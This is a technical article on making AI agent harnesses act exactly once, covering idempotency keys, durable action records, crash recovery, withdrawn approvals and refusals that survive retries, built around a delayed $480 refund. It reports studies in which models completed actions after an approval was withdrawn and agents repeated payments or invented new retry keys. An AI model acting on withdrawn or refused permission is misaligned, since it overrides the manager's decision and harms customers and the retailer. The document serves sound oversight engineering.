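In LIMBO's original setup, only two of the eleven non-idempotent write types accept a key. Li added a key option to all eleven, described it in the tool's documentation, and reran the same tasks and faults with nothing else changed. The agents attached keys in 98% of the episodes with a fault, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%.

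| What happened to the write | Duplicates with the original tools | With keys on every write | With keys and Li's guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ran, but the answer got lost | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| It ran, but the service reported an error | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| It ran 90 seconds after the agent sent it | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| A batch stopped halfway | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| It ran twice | 74% | 7% | 0% |

These figures pool four models. The guard, which attaches keys automatically, raised exactly-once success to 99%. In another comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol ran in four harnesses and created duplicates in 35% to 37% of episodes with the original tools. With keys available, it created no duplicates in any harness, even without the guard.

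Redelivery shows most clearly what keys add, since only a key on the very first request can stop the second copy.

Li traced the duplicates that remained after late commits. Agents repeated the write under its original key 432 times, and none of these repeats produced a duplicate. In 56 cases the first request had no key, and 68% of those ended in a duplicate. In two more, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates. In these 58 cases, the service could not connect the retry to the first request.

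Using keys also takes less time than waiting. With delays of up to two hours, agents with keys reached 92% exactly-once success in about one simulated minute and did better than even the one-hour wait. When every late request ran after exactly 90 seconds, agents with keys reached 91%, but the two-minute wait did better because it didn't depend on the agent reusing a key. A harness that always reuses the right key should eliminate that difference.

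These experiments are exploratory, like the tests of waiting, and their longest delay of two hours is too short to show what happens when a key expires.

### Who should make the key

The harness should generate the key once, when it saves the proposed action. Capable models are good at attaching keys, but the few they omit or change are enough to cause duplicates. In one of Li's episodes, Claude Opus 5.5 published a post under the key `lumen-7.11.2-announce-mastodon`, got a timeout, and safely repeated the call because it wrote the same key both times. If it had resumed after a weekend with a shortened transcript, it might have written `lumen-mastodon-7.11.2` instead, which could have created a second post.

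A network client alone cannot ensure that every retry uses the same key. Stripe's client library can generate a key and reuse it for its own automatic retries. If the application retries in a separate call or after a restart, Stripe tells developers to create the key themselves, save it and supply it with every attempt. Under journal replay, the key has to come from a recorded step, like any other value that could change. One of AWS's code samples uses the step's operation identifier as the key because it stays the same on every replay.

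A key made only from the call's arguments is always easy to reproduce, but it wouldn't be safe either. Featonby rejects this approach as a general rule because a caller may want two identical virtual servers. Suppose the customer with order 4417 returns a second item next week, also worth $480. Both refunds have the same arguments, so the service would treat the second as a repeat and return the first result, and the customer wouldn't receive the second $480. The digest that ties the manager's approval to the call can't distinguish the two refunds either, although it can show that a call hasn't changed.

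Some tools nevertheless build keys from the contents of the request. AWS's *Idempotency*, the guide to a utility for its cloud functions, defines the key as a hash of all or part of the incoming request. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) has each tool's description list the fields that form the key. Both designs can work if the key includes a field that identifies the intended action, such as a return number that the warehouse issues for each parcel.

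For the refund, the harness can create a random action identifier on Friday and derive the key from it:

```python
import hashlib
import uuid

# Friday: once, when the harness saves the proposed refund
action = {
    "action_id": str(uuid.uuid4()),
    "tool": "pay_refund",
    "arguments": {"order": 4417, "amount": 480, "currency": "USD"},
}
save(action)

# Monday: before every attempt
def key_for(action):
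    text = "refund-agent/live/" + action["action_id"]
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()
```

The result is 64 characters long, within Stripe's limit of 255, and contains no customer data, which Stripe asks developers to keep out of keys. The prefix separates live refunds from tests. The key must exclude anything that differs between attempts, including the time, the attempt number and the ID of the model's tool call.

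The harness then has to decide which events belong to the same action:

| Event | Key |
|---|---|
| The refund request times out and the harness sends it again | Same |
| The server restarts between two attempts | Same |
| The approval expires and the manager approves the same refund again | Same |
| The manager changes $480 to $400 before anything has been sent | New |
| The manager changes the amount after a request with an unknown outcome | Send nothing until the first request is settled |
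| The customer returns a second item worth $480 | New |

The third row is easy to get wrong because an earlier request may have gone out under the first approval, and a new key would let the service pay twice. The fifth row follows Stripe's rule for corrected requests, under which the caller uses a new key only after establishing that the original request neither succeeded nor is still running.

A stored identifier doesn't help if the model proposes the refund again and the harness gives that call a fresh key. This is another reason to hold any new refund on an order until someone settles the first.

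### When a pause outlasts the key

Some services keep idempotency keys for only a short time. Version 1 of Stripe's API may remove a key once it is 24 hours old, and Stripe then treats a request that reuses the key as a new request.

The weekend does no harm in the original example because the harness creates the action on Friday but first sends the refund at 9:11 on Monday. Retries are safe until 9:11 on Tuesday.

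Now suppose that the manager had approved the refund on Friday, the harness had sent it at 16:00, and the server had crashed before the answer arrived. The process starts again at 9:00 on Monday, 65 hours after the request. What a repeat would do depends on the service:

| Service | How long it keeps a key | Repeat on Monday at 9:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe, version 1 | At least 24 hours | May pay again |
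| Checkout.com | 24 hours by default | Counts as a new request |
| Lead Bank | 48 hours | The key has expired, so it may pay again |
| Stripe, version 2 | 30 days | Still protected |
| Amazon Pay | Indefinitely | Returns the saved result |

Under version 1, Stripe tells developers not to retry with either the old key or a new one after the first 24 hours. Instead, they should look up the refund, inspect the original request in Stripe's dashboard, and check its webhook events, the messages Stripe sends when something changes. If the outcome is still unclear, they should contact support before repeating the operation. The harness can enforce this by storing the time of the first attempt and blocking automatic repeats from shortly before the 24 hours end. It has to count from the first attempt because later ones don't extend the period.

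Stripe keeps idempotency keys for "at least 24 hours", so a test that pauses an agent over a weekend could pass because Stripe still has the key on Monday, and a later refund could still go out twice. Checkout.com, another payment company, also accepts keys for refunds, according to its *Idempotency* (2024), but in its test environment they last only 120 seconds by default. A three-minute pause there would produce a duplicate that the live service would have prevented.

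Featonby considers it impractical to keep keys forever and warns that an old key might eventually collide with a new one. Amazon keeps the key for a virtual server for as long as the server exists, plus an interval in which late requests could still arrive. Lead Bank's 48 hours start when the request is submitted, which would cover a single night but not this weekend. For an agent that regularly waits several days, the retention period is a reason to choose one payment service over another.

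### Tools that don't accept a key

Many tools offer no key at all. Li thinks that two in eleven is, if anything, generous compared with many real services.

The Model Context Protocol lets a service label a tool as idempotent, meaning that repeated calls with the same arguments have no further effect. In the June 2025 revision that Li cites, this label is only a hint. It gives the harness no key to send and doesn't require the service to detect repeats. A mistaken label on a refund tool could therefore lead the harness to issue the same refund twice. A harness should act on the hint only for services whose behaviour its developers have tested. Li proposes that tool protocols add a standard key argument, a status query for every write, and documented limits on how long requests can stay in progress.

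Some writes are harmless to repeat without a key because they set a value instead of adding to one. Setting an order's status to "returned" twice leaves it "returned". HTTP similarly defines the methods PUT and DELETE as idempotent, but not POST and PATCH, as Jena and Dalal (2024) note in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft standard for sending keys. AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests* lists actions that need no key, such as attaching an internet address to a virtual server.

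Repeating a call to LIMBO's refund tool is harmless because the tool always refunds a charge in full and rejects a second attempt. But the $480 refund on a $1,200 order could go through twice, because the payment service accepts several partial refunds. So two tools with the same name can need different treatment.

Even a naturally idempotent write can do damage if it arrives late. Suppose the harness sends a request to set order 4417 to "return accepted", and the request times out. An employee then inspects the parcel and changes the status to "return disputed". If the first request is still in a queue, it will overwrite her decision. A conditional write prevents this by making the change only if the current status is the one the harness expects. One of LIMBO's ticket tools offers this kind of check on a ticket's status.

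A conditional write also stops a plain repeat, because the first attempt has already changed the order's version. The rejection doesn't show who made the change, though. It could have been the first attempt or the colleague. Storing the action identifier in the record answers that question, and in a database that the retailer owns, it can also replace the key:

```sql
INSERT INTO store_credits (action_id, customer, amount)
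VALUES ('7f3c', 2208, 480)
ON CONFLICT (action_id) DO NOTHING;
```

This would work if the retailer gave the customer store credit and calculated the balance from these rows. The first attempt adds a row, and a repeat adds nothing because the identifier is already there. AWS recommends such writes, and warns against inserting rows without a uniqueness rule or increasing a counter without a condition. The table can't prevent a duplicate card refund, because the payment service moves the money outside the retailer's database.

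If a tool has none of these protections, the only option left is to send the call once and never repeat it automatically. AWS's toolkit for resumable programs offers this as an at-most-once setting. It durably records the start of a step before running it, and after an interruption it raises an error instead of running the step again. The setting applies to each attempt, so the developer also has to turn off retries. Even then, the step never runs if the process dies after recording the start but before sending the call, so AWS's claim that the two together guarantee exactly one run is too strong.

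### Undoing a duplicate

If a repeat has already gone through, the agent may be able to reverse it with another action, which engineers call compensation. LIMBO still counts the duplicate because, in Li's words, "a refunded double charge was still charged". The customer may have gone overdrawn or missed another payment before the refund.

For the duplicate refund, compensation would mean taking $480 back from the customer. The card payment might fail, or the customer might dispute it. An email can't be recalled, and a correction only adds another message. Compensation can also reverse the wrong action. One of LIMBO's tasks asks the agent to refund a duplicate charge, and Li checks that the agent hasn't refunded the original charge.

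Some systems for agents build compensation into a transaction, a group of actions that should all take effect or leave no trace. A database can guarantee this for its own records, but an agent's actions go to separate services. A transaction system can approximate this guarantee by delaying whatever can wait and preparing a reversal for everything else. In the refund example, it would reserve the $480 in the retailer's records, send the refund with its key, and hold the email until the payment service confirmed. If the service rejected the refund, the system would release the reservation and discard the email, so the customer would not receive a false promise.

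Li lists Atomix, by Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), and Cordon, by Chen and colleagues (2026), among the systems that provide transactional or compensating execution. According to Li, AgentRewind, by Zhuang and colleagues (2026), can instead return an agent's conversation and files to an earlier checkpoint, but it treats calls to outside services as irreversible and replays their results from its log. An agent that went back to a point before the refund would receive the recorded result, and the customer would be refunded only once.

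A timeout complicates any such transaction. If the refund's outcome is unknown, the system can't send the email, because the customer may not have the money. It can't safely cancel either, because if the refund is still queued, a reversal would have nothing to reverse and the refund could go through afterwards. The transaction has to stay open until the outcome of the refund request is known, and any reversal needs its own idempotency key.

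## Recovering after a crash and checking permission again

Suppose the payment service pays the refund and the server crashes a second later, before the harness has stored the service's response. The checkpoint still holds the approved call but doesn't show whether the harness sent it. The harness therefore needs an action record, a durable log of each intended call, the decision on it, its dispatch and its outcome. The harness has to keep this log, like the approval records, outside the run's saved state.

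### Writing the action record

For the refund, the harness works through six steps:

1. **Check permission.** The harness confirms that the approval covers the stored call and that it hasn't expired or been used, and that nobody has withdrawn it.
2. **Reserve the action.** It creates an entry under the action's identifier and marks the approval as used, both in one database transaction. If an entry already exists, it follows the restart procedure below.
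3. **Mark the entry in flight.**
4. **Dispatch the call**, with its idempotency key if the service accepts one.
5. **Save the evidence.** This is the payment service's answer, including its own number for the refund.
6. **Mark the entry complete** and link it to the evidence.

If an entry is reserved but not in flight, the payment never went out, so a restarted harness can continue without asking the manager for another approval. An entry marked only "used" wouldn't show whether the payment had gone out.

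The system also has to find the entry when the model proposes the same refund again under a new identifier. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 282 high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes. The agents proposed an equivalent call again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement and 24% after a handover or restart. Their system, CapLease, looks up each proposal by both the action and the person's confirmation. It matches a repeat of Monday's refund to the existing entry, but creates a new entry for a second item's refund, which the manager confirms separately.

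### Restarting from each state

After a crash, the harness reads the entry and acts on its state:

```python
def resume(action):
    entry = record.find(action.id)
    if entry is None:
        return start(action)               # steps 1 to 6
    if entry.state == "complete":
        return evidence.load(action.id)
    if evidence.exists(action.id):
        record.mark(action.id, "complete")
        return evidence.load(action.id)
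    if entry.state == "reserved":
        return check_and_send(action)      # step 1 again, then 3 to 6

    # In flight, and the harness has no saved answer
    finding, details = look_up(action)
    if finding == "paid":
        evidence.save(action.id, details)
        record.mark(action.id, "complete")
        return details
    if finding == "closed without paying":
        return check_and_send(action)
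    return hold_for_person(action)
```

Here is what the procedure does if the crash comes at different points of the refund:

| Last thing that happened | Entry | Does the customer have the money? | What the restarted harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check | None | No | Checks permission again and starts |
| Reservation | Reserved | No | Checks permission again, then sends |
| In-flight mark | In flight | No | Looks for the refund at the payment service |
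| Dispatch | In flight | Not yet | Looks for the refund, but an empty list doesn't settle the question |
| Payment | In flight | Yes | Looks for the refund, finds it and marks the entry complete |
| Saving the answer | In flight, with evidence | Yes | Marks the entry complete without contacting the service |
| Completion mark | Complete | Yes | Returns the saved answer and moves on to the email |

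The email needs an entry of its own, since a crash just after sending it would otherwise lead to a second one.

Three rows of the table are marked "in flight" with no evidence, but the customer has the money in only one of them. The harness distinguishes them through reconciliation, which means settling an unknown outcome by checking for evidence at the service it called. Xu's runtime allows three findings: the effect took place, it didn't, or its status is unknown, in which case the entry stays in flight.

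In *KedgeFlow* (2026), a control system for company agents, the harness can establish from its own record that it never dispatched a reserved refund, but it needs evidence from the payment service to establish that a dispatched refund had no effect. *KedgeFlow* also rules out automatically making a used approval available again, since the first request may still be on its way. Its current software follows these rules only in part and can't yet repair entries left behind by a crash.

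### Replacing a request that may still arrive

Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, set a strict condition for sending a replacement. The service must certify that the original request had no effect, and must also block it from taking effect later. They call this block a delivery fence. A service can provide one only if it:

- identifies the original request by a stable name;
- can close that request so that a late copy has no effect;
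- answers queries in a way that distinguishes a closed request from a completed one;
- remembers the closure for as long as recovery might take.

Cancelling the harness's retry is not enough, because a copy may already have been sent. If the fence is in place, the replacement gets a new key but stays under the original reservation, so one approval still allows only one refund.

Tong and colleagues tried this with payments in Stripe's test mode. In each of 30 trials, they cancelled an existing payment, Stripe rejected later attempts to confirm it, and exactly one replacement went through. In ten more trials, they crashed their system after Stripe had cancelled the payment but before the system had recorded the cancellation. The restarted system did not send a replacement until it had looked up the cancellation at Stripe. None of the trials produced a duplicate. Stripe could still cancel all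 of these payments, so the results don't show that a refund already in a queue can be closed the same way.

### When the outcome stays unknown

If the service can neither report the outcome nor close the request, the refund must stay unresolved until a person decides. Joshi says the harness can either return "outcome unknown, check before repeating" as the result of the call or refuse new messages in that conversation until a person has dealt with the refund. If the harness returns that result and lets the conversation continue, the hold on new refunds for the order must stay in place.

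Blocking the whole conversation can hold up harmless work. For Zhu and colleagues, recovery includes working out which remaining tasks can safely continue. For example, the agent could book an inspection of the returned parcel, but it shouldn't email the customer about the money.

The record should also include the manager's decision, her name and the evidence she relied on. If the payment service confirms that the refund went through, she can close the entry as complete. If she decides to pay again without knowing whether the first refund went through, the second is a new action that she approves at the retailer's risk. A reversal also needs separate permission and its own entry because, as Zhu and colleagues note, an attempt to undo an action can itself have an unknown outcome.

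### Keeping the record intact

A restart is only as reliable as the record. If the line marking a refund as in flight is missing, the harness will treat the refund as unsent even though it was dispatched.

A log can lose such lines when several processes write to it at once. In tests for *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a log lost 9.7% of its records with two writers, 21.9% with four and 31.3% with eight. Adding a file lock and a forced write to disk eliminated the loss but made each write about 4.5 times slower. The code that read the log had also skipped damaged lines silently, so nobody would have noticed the gaps without a separate check. Joshi's harness allows only one engine to write to a log and rejects a second after a short wait.

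A write can also be less durable than it seems. Joshi explains that a record handed to the operating system survives if the process dies, but it must be forced onto the storage device to survive a power cut. For payments, the harness should force the in-flight mark to disk before it sends the call.

Backups need the same care. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) allows the permission system to be unavailable for a while but accepts effectively no loss of receipts. If the retailer restored Sunday night's backup of the action record on Monday afternoon, the record would be missing the 9:11 refund, and the harness could send it again.

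### Crashing the record on purpose

Xu tested a record of this kind in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*. The study injected ten classes of fault, including invalid permission, crashes at three points, lost or late answers, pauses, repeated delivery, tampering, and failures to write the evidence or the completion mark. The simulated service could add an alert, update a ticket, or change a case's status if its current status was the expected one. A separate log at the service counted the changes actually made.

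Xu collected 96 responses from two models on 24 constructed cases, then replayed them in 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, so no model ran during the trials.

The full runtime had a permission check, an action record, idempotency keys, reconciliation and sealed evidence. Xu compared it with three simpler configurations. The first kept its state in memory and allowed calls even when their permission was invalid, while the second rejected those calls. The third also stored permissions and an ordinary log on disk. None of the three had reservations or protection against repeats. Xu also ran ablations, testing versions of the full runtime with one part removed.

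| Outcome, on each platform | Full runtime | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Effects without valid permission | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 in the configuration that let such calls through |
| Repeated effects after crashes and replays | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 in each simpler configuration |
| Effects with no final entry in the record | 0 of 170 | 170 of 170 without the action record |
| Successful recoveries | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300 without the action record |
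| Ambiguous outcomes after a crash that followed the effect | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 without reconciliation |

The study takes its title from the last row, where reconciliation was turned off. The service still recognised repeated requests, so no action happened twice, but after every crash the runtime couldn't determine whether the action had taken place. A refund agent in this setup would have paid the right amount but couldn't have told the customer whether the refund had gone through.

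Removing the record also left the protection against duplicates in place, because the service still checked the keys. Xu can't tell which part of the record the recoveries depended on, because that ablation removed the reservation, the in-flight mark, the completion step and the suppression of repeated requests together.

The original trials of lost and late answers lacked proof that the faults had occurred, so Xu ran 100 more for each of five configurations. Each simpler configuration repeated the effect in 66 of its 100 trials, and the full runtime never did. The simpler configurations' other 34 trials all involved the status change, where the service's conditional write prevented a repeat by rejecting the second request because the case's status had already changed.

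The full runtime was less available because it required evidence before marking an action complete. When Xu injected faults into the writing of evidence, the runtime left 75 of 100 trials unresolved on each platform. The service had usually done its work by then, but the runtime had no saved answer. For the refund, leaving the action unresolved is the safer error, and the harness can resolve it by fetching the evidence from the payment service once storage works again.

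The evidence is limited to one author's preprint about one runtime, and Xu's team built both the runtime and the service it called. The thousands of trials reuse 42 distinct proposals, so running them on a second platform shows that the program behaves consistently but doesn't independently replicate the results. Xu has not published the code or the full data. The results are better evidence for what each mechanism does than for how often real agents would need it.

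### What durable recovery costs

The full runtime was much slower than the simplest configuration. Throughput fell from 319 operations a second to 42 on Linux and from 21 to 3 on Windows, in both cases to about a seventh of the original rate. Storing permissions and a log roughly halved throughput. Xu didn't time the other parts separately. The Windows machine wrote to an external USB drive. Each action took a median of four more database transactions and about ten kilobytes of storage.

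Forcing each record to disk can cause much of the slowdown. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) measured about 27,000 requests a second when records stayed in a buffer and about 240 when the system waited for the disk each time. The median delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) found a far smaller difference, with calls taking 0.35 milliseconds when idempotency records went to a file and 0.42 when the program also forced them to disk. Developers therefore need to measure the slowdown on the storage that the harness will use.

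Xu and colleagues report that CapLease takes an average of 0.92 milliseconds to issue, prepare and commit an authorization, and handles 4,650 operations a second with eight workers. *Nexus* (2026), a platform that runs agents across cloud servers and personal devices, journals its operations. This added 0.93 seconds to an ordinary task but reduced duplicate writes after the loss of a worker from six per task to none.

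These delays hardly matter for the refund agent, which has been waiting since Friday, and even 240 records a second is more than enough for approved refunds. A retailer could reduce the delays by recording calls with side effects but not lookups. Unresolved cases will probably be a bigger burden than disk writes, because each one takes up an employee's time.

### Permission withdrawn during the pause

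At 9:10 the manager approves the refund. At 9:20 she learns that the customer has also disputed the original card payment with the bank, and she withdraws her approval. If a crash has left the entry at "reserved", the restarted harness can still stop the refund, provided it checks permission again.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports that LangChain's approval component and OpenHands, a toolkit for coding agents, run an approved call without rereading the approval policy or any outside state. OpenAI's kit looks up the stored decision when the tool runs, but the application still has to update that decision when the manager withdraws approval.

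The model can't be relied on to detect that an approval no longer holds. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which an approval, or a fact behind it, changed partway through. The instructions allowed an action only while the approval and its conditions still held.

| Model | Unauthorized completions with no signal | With a notice of the change | With a tool for checking the status |
|---|---|---|---|
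| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |

The column without a signal is only partly a fair test of the models, because in 22 of the 36 cases nothing they could read would have revealed the change. Their use of the status tool shows more about their habits. GPT-5.6 Sol used it after the change in 34 cases, and Sonnet in only 12. A notice works well for the better models, but it has to reach them before they propose the call, and a harness that dispatches a stored call later does so without running the model again.

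The check therefore belongs in the harness, as close to dispatch as possible. Even then, the manager could withdraw her approval just after the check and just before the in-flight mark. Xu and colleagues prevent this by keeping approvals and actions in the same database, where a withdrawal and the step that prepares an action for dispatch can't both succeed, and whichever comes first wins. They ran 28,200 races between the two and found no violations. In the six-step procedure, the harness can get the same protection by repeating the permission check in the transaction that writes the in-flight mark.

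That is harder when the approvals are in another company's system. Santos-Grueiro proposes a short-lived, single-use reservation that the approval system issues for one exact action. The service accepts the reservation and makes the change in one operation. A withdrawal of approval may not take effect until the reservation expires. If the reservation lasts *τ* seconds and each clock is within *ε* seconds of the true time, the action can happen at most *τ* + 2*ε* seconds after issue. With a 30-second reservation and clocks accurate to a second, the refund could go out up to 32 seconds after the approval system issued the reservation, even if the manager had changed her mind in the meantime.

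Withdrawing permission doesn't recall the refund once the harness has dispatched it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case where the operator has received a message that cancellation succeeded, revoked the agent's credential and seen its process exit. The action can still go ahead because a queue at another company has already accepted the agent's message. In Zhu and Wang's small test suite, a scheduled action took effect in all three runs that only cancelled the work or stopped new permissions from being issued. The service rejected the action in the four runs where it had its own block in place, including one after a restart. Zhu and Wang report the shutdown as indeterminate if evidence from any service is missing, however much time has passed.

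### A timeout followed by a withdrawal

A restart is hardest to handle when permission for an action has been withdrawn and the harness has no record of whether the action went through. This happens when a refund request times out at 9:11, the manager withdraws her approval at 9:20, and the server restarts at 9:30. The harness no longer has permission to pay the refund, but the 9:11 request may have already paid it.

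Marla and Bhatnagar (2026), in *Permission to Retry*, tested this situation with a simulated refund. They wrote four recovery policies and ran each on two hosts, LangGraph and Temporal (a workflow engine that retries interrupted steps). They tested every policy against 14 sequences of events with three kinds of payment service: one that recognises repeated keys for a limited time, one that can only answer queries, and one that can do neither. This produced 42 histories for each policy on each host, or 336 in total. Scripts replaced models and people, and a checker compared each result with a payment log hidden from the recovering program.

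| Policy after the restart | Histories passed | Refunds completed correctly | Correctly denied | Left unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached retry: send again with a new key under the old permission | 30 of 42 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Revalidation: check permission, then send again with a new key | 36 of 42 | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Stable-key retry: send again with the original key | 31 of 42 | 16 | 15 | 0 |
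| Reconciliation: look up the earlier request and never send again | 42 of 42 | 21 | 15 | 6 |

A history can pass with no refund paid if the policy rightly denied the refund or left an unknown outcome open. The results on LangGraph and Temporal were identical, which means that neither engine corrected a bad policy. This isn't surprising, since both ran the same policy code.

Cached retry failed in 12 histories. Each time, it sent a refund again when the original was still pending or had already taken effect, and it reported success.

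Revalidation stopped sending refund requests once the manager had withdrawn permission, and kept the refund's status as unknown. Its six failures came in histories where permission was still valid. The check correctly found that a refund was allowed, but it didn't show whether the earlier request had gone through, so the policy paid a second refund when the customer had already received the first or was about to.

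Stable-key retry had the opposite weakness. Nine histories ended with more than one refund because the service didn't support keys or no longer had this one stored. In six histories, stable-key retry resent the request when it no longer had permission, and four of those also produced an extra refund. It completed only one more history than cached retry.

Reconciliation sent no refund requests, so it couldn't pay twice or act on withdrawn permission. It left six outcomes unknown. In three, the service couldn't answer queries, and either the acknowledgement was lost or the key had expired. In the other three, the original refund was still pending, so an empty query result didn't show whether it would go through.

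Its perfect score needs some caution because none of the sequences that Marla and Bhatnagar list includes a dispatched refund that gets lost. A policy that never sends again would leave that customer without the money. A working harness needs a way to send the refund again once the service confirms that the first request is closed and the manager's permission still holds. The study also comes from a single company, whose researchers wrote the policies, the simulated services and the checker, and haven't released the code. Because the 336 histories were scripted, the counts show which combinations break a policy, not how often they occur.

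### Permission to send and permission to look

The six permission failures depend on Marla and Bhatnagar's rule that every repeated dispatch needs current permission. Other designs don't share this rule. CapLease, for example, treats a repeat with the same key as part of an action that already had permission, so recovery may continue after permission is withdrawn if the action was prepared before the withdrawal. Marla and Bhatnagar acknowledge this and say their results shouldn't be held against systems that never promised the stricter rule.

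If the payment service paid the refund at 9:11:02, repeating the request with the same key returns the stored result and does no harm. If the original request was lost, the repeat pays $480 at 9:30, ten minutes after the manager withdrew her approval. The harness can't determine which will happen before it sends the repeat. When someone may withdraw approval for an action, the harness should therefore follow the stricter rule and use a query that can't pay anything.

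Looking up whether a refund was paid needs its own permission. In Marla and Bhatnagar's tests, that permission stays valid after the permission to pay is withdrawn, but this may not be true of real systems. If the retailer cancels the agent's only credential for the payment service, the harness can't pay or find out whether the customer has been paid once, twice or not at all. A separate read-only credential, which the harness holds and the model can't use for anything else, avoids this.

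When the program had stored the service's answer before the interruption, reconciliation completed the history without needing to query the service. This worked with all three kinds of service, including the one that answers no queries. That is the reason to save the answer as soon as it arrives, before the harness updates anything else.

At 9:30, the harness looks up the refund with its read-only credential. If it finds a payment, it records the payment as made at 9:11:02 under an approval that was valid at the time, and tells the manager that she withdrew her approval too late. Taking the money back would be a new action, which she would have to approve. If it finds no payment, the harness keeps the entry open, sends no refund, and stores the withdrawal of approval where every later attempt has to check it.

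## Recording a refusal so that no retry runs the call

Suppose the manager refuses the refund because the customer never returned the goods. The payment service has received nothing, so there is no outcome to look up. It makes sense for the harness to keep looking for an answer after a timeout, but here the manager has already given one. Sending the call again would either bring the same refusal or issue the refund against the manager's decision.

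Most retry software sorts results only into successes and failures, so it treats a refused call as a failure and can retry it. A refused refund can therefore go out later without anyone choosing to send it.

### Refusals raised as errors

Programs often raise an error when a step can't finish, and developers can easily report a refusal the same way. In Genkit's Go example of a money transfer, the tool returns an ordinary error, "transfer rejected by user", when the person declines. According to Genkit's *Agent error handling*, a turn with a failed tool reports the status INTERNAL, whatever status the tool returned. Code in the same process can still recognise the tool's own error, but a program that checks only the status can't distinguish the manager's refusal from a broken database connection.

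After a failed turn, Genkit keeps the conversation up to the last completed round of tool calls so the application can retry from there. The refused call didn't complete, so the retry would probably start from a transcript with no refusal in it, and the model could propose the refund again. Genkit doesn't retry on its own, and its optional retry feature repeats only the call to the model. The risk comes from application code that responds to INTERNAL by rerunning the turn.

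Some workflow engines retry a failed step, such as a call to an outside service, by default. Temporal calls such a step an activity and repeats it until it succeeds or someone cancels it. Temporal waits one second before the first retry, then doubles the delay each time, up to 100 seconds. By default, it doesn't limit the number of attempts, and its list of errors not to retry is empty. If the refund activity raised the manager's refusal as an ordinary error and failed instantly each time, Temporal would run it 41 more times in the first hour.

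The effect of those runs depends on the code inside the activity. If the code reads a stored refusal, every run ends in refusal and the agent stays stuck, but no refund is paid. If it requests a new decision each time, the manager gets up to 41 more requests, and approving one by mistake pays the refund. If it rereads the limit for automatic refunds, raising that limit to $500 at 9:40 would let the next attempt pay the refund without anyone's approval.

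Temporal's *Error handling* lists authorization failures among the errors developers should mark as non-retryable. The activity can set a flag on the error, or the calling program can add the error's type to its retry policy. Temporal checks only the outermost error, so if code catches the refusal and wraps it in a generic error to add detail, Temporal misses the flag and runs the activity again.

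Temporal advises developers to reserve the flag for errors where retrying is "guaranteed to be futile", such as an invalid email address. A refusal, however, needs the flag because another attempt might be allowed. A developer who followed Temporal's advice literally could leave calls refused by an unreliable checker open to retries.

Joshi observed a related mistake in a test with a simulated model provider. The provider refused a request, but the harness reported the refusal as an empty reply and sent the request again.

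### Refusals that a restart loses

The example program in OpenAI's guide saves the paused run to a file, reads it back, asks the person for a decision and resumes the run without first saving the decision. If the program crashed just after the manager rejected the refund, the file would still list the refund as undecided. The restarted program would ask again, and a colleague covering for the manager might approve it. An application should save the state a second time, between recording the rejection and resuming the run.

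Rejecting the refund tool for the rest of the run wouldn't solve this. The rejection is stored in that run's state, so it wouldn't carry over to a new run. It would also block refunds on other orders in the original run.

In other cases the model receives a refusal that isn't saved. *Tool Approval* describes an agent library from the database company Convex. If someone starts an unrelated request while approvals are pending, the library gives the model a denial for each one, with the reason "auto-denied: new generation started". This keeps the transcript valid, but the library doesn't save these denials, and the approvals stay pending in storage.

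Suppose an employee asks the refund agent about another order on Saturday, while a refund is awaiting approval. The model receives a denial for the refund and may tell the employee that the retailer has turned it down, even though the manager can still approve the original request on Monday. Keeping the request open is sensible, because an unrelated question shouldn't affect her decision, but the model should receive "still waiting for approval" instead of a denial. Novu, a messaging platform, also denies pending calls automatically when the user sends a new message (Novu, *tool approval*).

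### Two workers, or no answer at all

Mastra's *Human-in-the-loop* describes an open-source agent toolkit in which any server can find a paused run in shared storage and resume it, so two servers could load the same run. Suppose the manager refuses the refund while a colleague approves it by email. Each server reads the refund as pending and writes the answer it received. Unless the application guards against this, the later answer overwrites the earlier one, and the approval may replace the refusal.

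An answer can also reach the wrong call. Mastra's functions for approving and declining accept a call identifier but don't require one. Without it, the answer applies to the most recently paused call. If a voucher is also waiting, the manager's "no" to the refund could decline the voucher instead and leave the refund pending.

Code can treat a refusal as a missing answer. In one of Mastra's examples, a tool pauses itself and requests approval whenever the value `approved` is not true, so a reviewer who answers `approved: false` gets the same request again.

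The reverse mistake, sending any call whose decision isn't "refused", does more harm because the harness will also send calls that nobody has looked at. A rule such as "pay unless the manager objects by 17:00" has this effect by design. In the weekend example, the harness would follow that rule and pay the refund on Friday, after the manager had gone home.

Mastra can also resume paused tools automatically by having the agent extract the data each tool needs from the user's next message. It excludes tools that use its built-in approval setting, so a chat message can't approve them. The exclusion doesn't cover a tool that pauses itself to ask for approval. If a developer turned on automatic resumption for such a tool, the model might read "OK, thanks" as a yes.

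### Making a refusal final

To prevent these failures, the harness stores the refusal as a final state, which no retry, restart or later approval can change. For the refund, this takes five steps:

1. **Create a decision entry on Friday.** The harness stores it under the action's identifier, outside the run's saved state, and sets it to "pending".
2. **Save the refusal before doing anything else.** When the manager says no, the harness updates the entry before it resumes the run or notifies anyone.
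3. **Give the model a result without dispatching the call.** The result goes into the transcript under the original call's identifier and states that the refund was not performed, who refused it and why.
4. **Check stored refusals first.** The harness does this on every resume and for every new proposal, before it consults any rule that could allow the call.
5. **Treat silence as no permission.** If the request expires, the harness sets the entry to "expired" and sends nothing.

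Step 2 needs a single conditional write, so that two servers can't both decide:

```sql
UPDATE decisions
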